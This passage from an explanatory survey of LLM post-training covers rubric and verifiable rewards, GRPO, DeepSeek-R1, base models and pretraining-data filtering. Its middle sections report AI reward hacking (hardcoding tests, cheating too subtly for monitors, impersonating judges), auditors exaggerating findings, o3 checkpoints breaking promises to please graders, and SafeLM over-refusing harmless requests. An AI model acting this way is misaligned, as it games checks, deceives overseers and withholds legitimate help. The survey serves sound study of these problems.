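where $c_k$ is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets criterion $k$, and 0 if not. A rubric for a question about a drug might give 5 points for naming its most dangerous side effect, 3 for citing a relevant trial and 2 for saying what remains uncertain. An answer that does everything except cite a trial scores 0.7. The criteria can require particular facts, whereas the propositions in Rule Based Rewards mostly described how the model should refuse or comply.

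*SciLENS* (2026) used rubrics to train an agent that searches scientific literature and writes up the evidence. Over 1,200 training steps, its reward climbed steeply and levelled off near 80. The agent started with about 48 tool calls per task, briefly used fewer, then explored more widely, and finally became more economical. These results show that training was stable and that the agent learned to satisfy the rubric. The developers also see them as progress towards thorough, well-checked work, but a reward curve would look much the same if the agent had learned to write reports that merely appeared thorough to the grader.

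Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that kind of failure when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor to investigate other models and report hidden bad behaviour. At first, they scored each investigation on its own. One reward measured how concerning the findings were, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. The other was a pass or fail on targets in which the researchers had planted a hidden behaviour. With these rewards, the auditor learned to exaggerate or to state conclusions it had not established.

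Asking a judge to compare two investigations of the same target worked better. This made the method more like RLHF, with an AI judge making the comparisons instead of people. The researchers also had to include harmless targets because the auditor otherwise raised too many false alarms, just as Mu and colleagues had to balance requests to refuse with requests to answer. After these changes, the small model matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on the researchers' overall measure.

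### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the model's answer. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it does not. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known solution. For programming, it runs the code on a set of tests. It can also check instructions about form, such as a limit of 200 words or a ban on commas. A fluent but wrong answer gets no reward, and the developer does not need to train a reward model or pay for a label on every new answer.

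DeepSeek introduced GRPO, now a common algorithm for this kind of training, in 2024. PPO uses a value network to estimate how much reward to expect at each token. GRPO does without that network by sampling a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and using their average reward as the expectation. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

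where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one, and they average 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, or 0.433. The right answer's advantage is therefore $0.75/0.433$, or about $+1.73$, and each wrong answer's is $-0.25/0.433$, or about $-0.58$.

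GRPO then changes the policy in much the same way as PPO. In its original form, it maximises the average over prompts of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for the $t$-th token of answer $i$. Every token in an answer has the same advantage. If the right answer contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. If a wrong answer has nine sound steps and one mistake, all ten become less likely. Over many samples, the sound steps should appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, and the errors average out to some extent.

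Dividing by $|y_i|$, the answer's length, also weakens the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Some later versions of GRPO drop this division.

If a fraction $p$ of a group is right, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

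A rare right answer therefore gets a large advantage. If only one answer in a group of 64 is right, its advantage is about 7.9, while each wrong answer has an advantage of about $-0.13$. But if all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the group adds nothing to the update apart from the KL penalty. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of producing at least one right answer in a group of 16. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 600.

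The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the base model already does. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this with models trained on records of a game in which a key usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When 1 in 23 decisions in the records was a switch, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When switches were rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of using the key and did worse than no reinforcement learning.

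What the model learned by trying the hammer in some situations carried over to others, though. In one run, it never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during reinforcement learning, yet the probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tuned by SFT or distillation wrote many more tokens that the base model did not rank first than models tuned by reinforcement learning did. Under the base model, reasoning written after reinforcement learning was also about as probable as reasoning written before it, while reasoning written after SFT or distillation was much less probable. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed a small number of critical tokens and left most of the text alone. Changing a few tokens can still alter what an agent does, for example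 if one of them determines whether it edits the program or the test.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration of verifiable rewards is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it by applying GRPO to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT beforehand. One part of the reward was for accuracy, which a program checked against known answers or test cases. The other part was for format, with the reasoning and final answer in separate pairs of tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it had found that models could exploit them in large-scale training.

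R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and go back to try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. Scores in this range are no longer remarkable, as MiMo-V2-Flash's results on the following year's AIME show. R1-Zero mattered because it showed that a developer could get long, effective reasoning from a base model without any human examples or preferences.

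However, R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, such as English and Chinese, in a single answer. The reward had no term for clarity, so unreadable reasoning scored as well as clear reasoning if the final answer was right. The reward also didn't cover tone, honesty about uncertainty, or which requests to refuse. R1-Zero had undergone a lot of post-training but almost no alignment tuning, beyond learning to use the required tags.

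For the main DeepSeek-R1 model, the company brought back much of what it had left out. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered accuracy, but people found the output easier to read. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples of reasoning and other tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checks run by programs with reward models trained on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek published the weights of both models.

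### Passing the check without doing the task

Flattery does not earn a higher score from a program that checks answers, but the program may still accept something its developer did not want. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly without solving the task as intended. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives hardcoding test cases as an everyday example. If a test expects a function to return 120 when given 5, the model can write code that returns 120 for that input and does nothing useful for any other.

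GRPO reinforces such a trick in the same way as a real solution. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a difficult programming task, where one passes by hardcoding the expected outputs and three honest attempts fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of $+1.73$ and each honest one gets $-0.58$. Training then makes each token of the cheating attempt more likely, including any reasoning about how to fool the tests.

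*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested whether models would learn to exploit deliberate loopholes in four kinds of environment. In one, the reward followed a proxy measure instead of the real goal, and in another the model could tamper with its own reward. A third had the model evaluate its own work, and the fourth involved complying with rules only in certain contexts. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

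Reward hacking also occurs beyond artificial environments. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the published safety reports for recent frontier models describe it. The hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved, and some have caused incidents outside the laboratory.

A monitor can read each attempt and take away the reward when it sees a hack, but monitors miss some hacks. If a monitor catches four out of five, the fifth still earns a full reward, and training reinforces whatever made it hard to detect. A monitor that works well at the start of training can therefore become useless later. Hu and colleagues mention models that learned to cheat too subtly for an AI judge to notice, and others that impersonated the judge.

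Their alternative, called GRAFT, lets the model learn from the hacks that the monitor catches, but confines that learning to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Since the monitor no longer affects the reward, hiding its hacks earns the model no extra reward. Deleting the parameters can also remove hacks that the monitor never caught, presumably because caught and uncaught hacks share much of the same mechanism. The full paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), covers reinforcement learning on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In a larger test, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on frontier models' work that included reward hacking, and it did not start reward hacking.

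### Siding with the grader

A model may hack a test out of a narrow habit, such as skipping any test that looks difficult. It may also do so through reward-seeking, a more general tendency to represent whatever is grading it and adjust its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an example. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

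Such behaviour is hard to measure, because a model whose goal is to please its grader acts the same as one whose goal is to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpful answers. Telling the model in the prompt what its grader rewards does not reliably distinguish the two, since a capable model may treat the statement as a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's beliefs through training.

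They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides, and fine-tuned two copies of each model on them. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users preferred ordinary loops. For the other, they said the reverse. None of the documents showed an AI following either preference. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured the gap

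$$P(f \mid \text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users prefer not-}f) \;-\; P(f \mid \text{grader prefers not-}f,\ \text{users prefer } f)$$

where $P$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, here list comprehensions. A model that ignored both preferences would show no gap, and one that followed users would show a negative gap. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. Setting the two parties against each other matters because a model that only learned about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it.

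To test the measure, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weights model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the version trained to please users favoured them over the grader. The researchers think this version learned its role less well than the other two.

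They then applied the measure to four checkpoints, none of them safety-trained, from a reinforcement learning run that made o3 more capable. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap changed much less when the grader was not involved, for instance when the documents set users against the leadership. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. The evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

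Using list comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. In the other version, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership insisted on completing the task at any cost. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

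| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading any version of the documents, perhaps because all of them made honesty more prominent. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than either number alone, and it grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In log-odds, which the researchers prefer for their coding measurements because percentages cannot go beyond 0 or 100, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

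The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. It was honest 91% of the time under one set of beliefs, and someone who saw only that result might have called it trustworthy. The percentages come from intermediate versions of a model that is now old, and OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, so they don't describe the released product. They show that a capability-focused training run can produce this tendency without anyone intending it.

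Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. On list comprehensions, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had judged the weaker hacker. Training a model to cheat on particular tests can apparently make it more responsive to graders in general.

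More recent models show signs of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. However, a model can notice that it is being graded and still do what the user asked.

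Reward-seeking is also hard to train away. If a developer penalises a bad behaviour, a reward-seeking model can learn to avoid that behaviour and still seek reward in other ways. As long as it predicts the grader correctly, it gets the same rewards as a model that shares the developer's aims, so GRPO cannot distinguish between them. Alignment tests have the same weakness, since a model that recognises a test can give the answer it expects to score well.

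### Why such traits spread

Nobody has to reward a trait directly for it to spread in reinforcement learning. It is enough that answers with the trait score better on average than answers without it. Let $q$ be the share of answers that show the trait, and let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the average rewards with and without it. The expected reward is $q s_1 + (1-q)s_0$. If one parameter $\theta$ sets the log-odds of the trait, so that $q = \sigma(\theta)$, then

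$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = q(1-q)(s_1 - s_0)$$

The trait becomes more common whenever $s_1$ is greater than $s_0$. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1% of its answers, and doing so raises its success rate from 50% to 70%. The slope is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.2$, or about 0.002. Once half the answers contain such reasoning, the slope is 0.05, about 25 times as steep. A useful trait that starts rare can therefore spread slowly for a long time and then quickly.

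Real models have many competing traits. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that predates the more formal work of December 2026, uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking would win against "local" skills, which earn reward in one environment without the model thinking about the grader. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it works better from the start and the local skill does not catch up too quickly, or if it starts out no better but improves faster.

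Training in more environments can also favor reward-seeking. A trick for one kind of spreadsheet task helps only with such tasks, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards may help in every environment, and practice in each one reinforces it in the others. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it starts out very rare, if the environments are varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes, and the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities.

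The post describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it assumes that every answer is one of two types, and that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader does not improve answers that do think about it. A reader also objected that transfer between environments cannot define reward-seeking, because arithmetic transfers well too. Varied training should favour any broadly useful skill, and the developer wants most of those skills. The toy model's conclusion holds only if thinking about the grader gives an advantage that ordinary competence does not.

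Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, generalises the idea into a framework called trait selection decomposition. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, want to measure each training pressure that makes a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause of a bad trait instead of penalising its symptoms. They tested the framework on actual reinforcement learning runs.

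The usual advice is to train on a wider range of situations. This helps when a model has learned something too narrow, as Claude 4 had when its safety training consisted almost entirely of chats. If the toy model is right about variety, more variety may not help with a model that has learned to please graders, because that strategy also works in the new situations. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking at successive checkpoints during training, not only once the model is finished.

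## What an untuned model does, and what pretraining can build in

Every tuning method starts from a base model, but a developer can also leave that model untuned. Without alignment tuning, the model does not reliably answer questions and has little protection against harmful requests. It still has its knowledge and some behaviour that people usually credit to tuning. Developers can also shape a model's knowledge and conduct by changing its pretraining text.

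### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. It ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly set the tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or began a refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Tokens that carried facts rarely changed, and the two models agreed more as the answer went on.

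This measure can understate the importance of tuning. The base model only continued text the chat model had written, so it never had to start an answer by itself. In an answer of 200 tokens, about 16 would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and if one of them begins a refusal, it determines the rest of the answer.

The researchers then tried to get the same behaviour from a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens of text before every question, so a server can process that text once and reuse the result. The text contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three example exchanges. In one, the user asks about renewable energy; in another, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights; and in the third, for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the third sympathises with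 the user, explains why torture is wrong and suggests better ways to deal with the theft.

GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts, and ChatGPT graded the safety of the answers to 200 harmful ones. The scores run from 1 to 5, and the average covers six qualities.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base with a plain template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, base with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
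| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B, base with URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned version | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, base with a plain template | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B, base with URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

On the two stronger base models, the URIAL prompt outperformed the developers' own tuning. Tuning had also introduced faults in some models. When the base Mistral model was given URIAL, it correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the tuned version answered that it had not. The Llama 2 70B chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

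However, the researchers wrote their examples in the style of ChatGPT's answers, with friendly openings and numbered lists, and OpenAI's models graded the results. The scores may partly reflect that style, much as GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers to more accurate ones. Lin and colleagues accept that tuning may be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, which scores a model's replies to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10. OpenAI gave the researchers access to the base version of GPT-4.

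| Model | Base with URIAL, first reply | Base with URIAL, second reply | Tuned, first reply | Tuned, second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 8.29 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

Prompting came close to tuning for Llama 2 70B, one of the models in the original study, but fell well short for the newer models, especially on the follow-up question. The examples in the prompt were all single exchanges, and adding a second turn to them raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-ups from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

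Part of URIAL's success came from how tokens were chosen. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies without any examples or instructions, against 7.00 with URIAL. Random sampling hurt the base model much more than the tuned one, so tuning, among other things, makes good answers likely enough that ordinary sampling produces them.

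The examples seem to work mainly by showing the model what an answer looks like. Zhao and colleagues found that the general instructions made no clear difference. Removing the questions from the examples hardly changed the score, but pairing each question with another question's answer cut it from 6.99 to 5.04. Adding more good examples helped at first, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30. With the same high-quality examples, prompting and SFT did about equally well on first replies, but SFT did clearly better on follow-ups.

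### Refusals in base models

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, despite Llama 2's very low safety scores. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", which probably missed some refusals. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

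Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were recent, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. Evidence from the models' internals suggested that tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism in the two newer models and had changed LLaMA 1 more. LLaMA 1 was also less capable, which may account for some of the difference.

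Readers of the post questioned whether the newer models were really untuned. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe output. Alibaba had mixed instruction data into Qwen2's pretraining and had used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. The model tested was from the previous generation, Qwen 1.5, about which Alibaba had published less. Kissane and colleagues accepted this uncertainty as a limitation.

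Chatbot text in the pretraining data cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 refused about as often without it. One of the researchers also tested Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public, and it refused 13% of the requests. A commenter's simpler explanation was that the prompts labelled the speaker as an assistant, and assistants in ordinary writing often decline to do harmful things. A base model would probably refuse less often if the speaker were labelled a "henchman". Newer data may have changed the wording of refusals more than their frequency, but three models are too few to be sure.

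The word "base" therefore no longer guarantees that a model was trained without instruction data. Even research models may have been trained on some. The 2026 experiments on alignment pretraining described below, for example, added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions late in pretraining so that the models would learn the test format. Arcee AI chose the name Trinity-Large-TrueBase for a checkpoint trained without instruction data. Anyone who wants a model without an assistant's habits has to check what was in the pretraining data. Comparisons between base and tuned models may also understate the effect of instruction data, since both may have been trained on some.

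### Harmful answers and copied text

Without URIAL, the Llama 2 base models scored 1.57 and 1.50 out of 5 for safety, and the larger model was no safer than the smaller one. The prompts were chosen to provoke harmful answers, so these scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. Results also depend heavily on the test. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), attacks from the JB-Completions benchmark succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model that the researchers had trained themselves. The evidence on toxic language in ordinary use is older and weaker. InstructGPT produced less toxic language than GPT-3 only when told to be respectful.

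Base models are also more likely to copy their training data. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) gave models the opening of a passage from the web or a book and checked whether the continuation matched the original for more than half its length. They also asked for stories, poems and speeches, and measured how much of the output consisted of 11-word sequences found in a large collection of training text. The results below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B and two stages of Tülu 3.

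| Model | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.4 | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| After SFT | 22.1 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| After SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 |

This tuning was not designed to prevent copying, and it did not erase the text from the model's memory. When asked, the fully tuned model could still recite the openings of famous books and poems about as often as the base model. Chen and colleagues then trained it further with DPO to prefer paraphrases, and taught it to follow a system prompt that allowed or forbade copying. The model recalled 27.5% of the quotations when copying was allowed and 10.5% when it was forbidden. A developer worried about copyright or private data therefore cannot assume that a tuned model no longer stores text just because it rarely repeats it.

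### Why base models are better calibrated

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to a question and grouping those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. For a calibrated model, when that share is 70%, the largest group should be right on 70% of such questions.

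The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and the SFT model were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

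The pretraining loss explains much of this. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its favourite answer with probability 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If there is only one alternative, the average loss is

$$-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the model's confidence to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, its minimum. Pretraining thus pushes the model's confidence towards its accuracy. SFT uses the same loss, which may be why it did less damage.

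A reward for correct answers, by contrast, favours a model that always gives its most probable answer, so its answers don't reflect its uncertainty. In the same example, such a model is right 60% of the time. A model that gives that answer 60% of the time and the alternative 40% of the time is right only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%, of the time.

The explanation holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers are likely to be distributed. It usually cannot when it has to reason to an answer. As Nakkiran and colleagues predicted, base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. They became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. The advantage of base models applies mainly to questions they can answer directly.

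### Variety and reliability

Tuned models also give less varied answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced this through the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's average effect as a percentage of the base model's variety. The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

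| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The stage at which variety disappeared seems to depend on the data as well as the method. Think's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from several sources. But Instruct's SFT also started from Think's SFT model, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the data. Switching off Think's reasoning did not bring the variety back, so the researchers conclude that the loss is in the weights.

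Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt and the Think model 93%. With 16 attempts each, both found a right answer at least 94% of the time, so tuning mostly made the model more reliable at something it could already do. On IFEval, by contrast, 83% of the lost variety was still missing when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers.

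Stories show the trade-off between variety and quality most clearly. The base model's 16 stories contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, and the tuned models' contained about 2.6. Yet a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety, but their stories were no better than the base model's because their training hadn't rewarded good stories. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found a similar trade-off in Llama 3 8B on open-ended requests: the base model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse, and the tuned version's scored 5.95 times as high for quality.

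On some tasks, though, a model does better by being unpredictable. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), West and Potts asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, while the base models chose much more evenly. The models also played hide and seek against a program that could see their probabilities and searched the most likely hiding place. A perfectly random player would win 71.4 percentage points more often than it lost. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 51 points more often than it lost, while Meta's tuned version lost 38 points more often than it won. In a small contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original and the tuned models' more pleasant.

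*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models' predictions with records of human behaviour, and base models also did better than their tuned counterparts here, in almost every comparison. Across successive generations of Qwen, the base models improved at this and their lead over the tuned models grew. A researcher who wants to simulate survey answers or consumer choices therefore has reason to use a base model, even if it would make a poor assistant.

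### Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. An alternative is to keep the model from learning that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological weapons and some without it.

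The filter first searched every document for terms on a blocklist. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two and were kept. The more selective version then used a small classifier to choose which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms, about 8 to 9% of the total, including a lot of harmless science.

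The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Choosing the longest option gets 46% of the original questions right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on another version, in which they never saw the options side by side. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

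Filtering also held up much better than earlier safeguards when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, while earlier methods had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of those methods, circuit breaking, alters a pretrained model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not affect the filtered models.

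O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much for a determined attacker. They think collecting good data would be harder, because even the fairly harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to build.

Filtering does not help if someone supplies the missing information later. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models could use it to answer questions, as the unfiltered model could. A model with web search could presumably do the same. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such text, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. The models were far less capable than current ones, and the tests covered factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or carry out an attack.

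Filtering may work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The effect grew with the amount of training.

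*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, reviews the wider evidence. Filtering seems to work for whole areas of science and engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. It was also ineffective in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much they filtered, which makes such failures hard to explain. It is unclear whether filtering could remove knowledge of computer attacks without also removing knowledge of computer defence, since the two overlap heavily.

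The difference is probably because a fact about a virus appears in few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or agree to a bad request. Some models trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and then tuned for safety, were easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because they had not learned to recognise what they were meant to avoid.

### Adding text about good conduct

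Developers have had more success influencing a model's conduct by adding text to the pretraining data than by removing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why, then included these dialogues in the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* added short reflections on safety to pretraining text. Two versions of this method cut the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.89% to 2.92% and 1.01%.

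Pretraining can also teach a model to refuse too much. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM, the model from the *Safety Pretraining* project, refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, which it called inappropriate. SafeLM also refused to help with an advertisement for nappies because they were a children's product.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary data, and another used data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic text, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. For one of these models, the synthetic text showed AIs in difficult situations behaving well and explaining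 why they had rejected the alternative, while for the other it showed them behaving badly.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the others. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action when told that it was an AI assistant.

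| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

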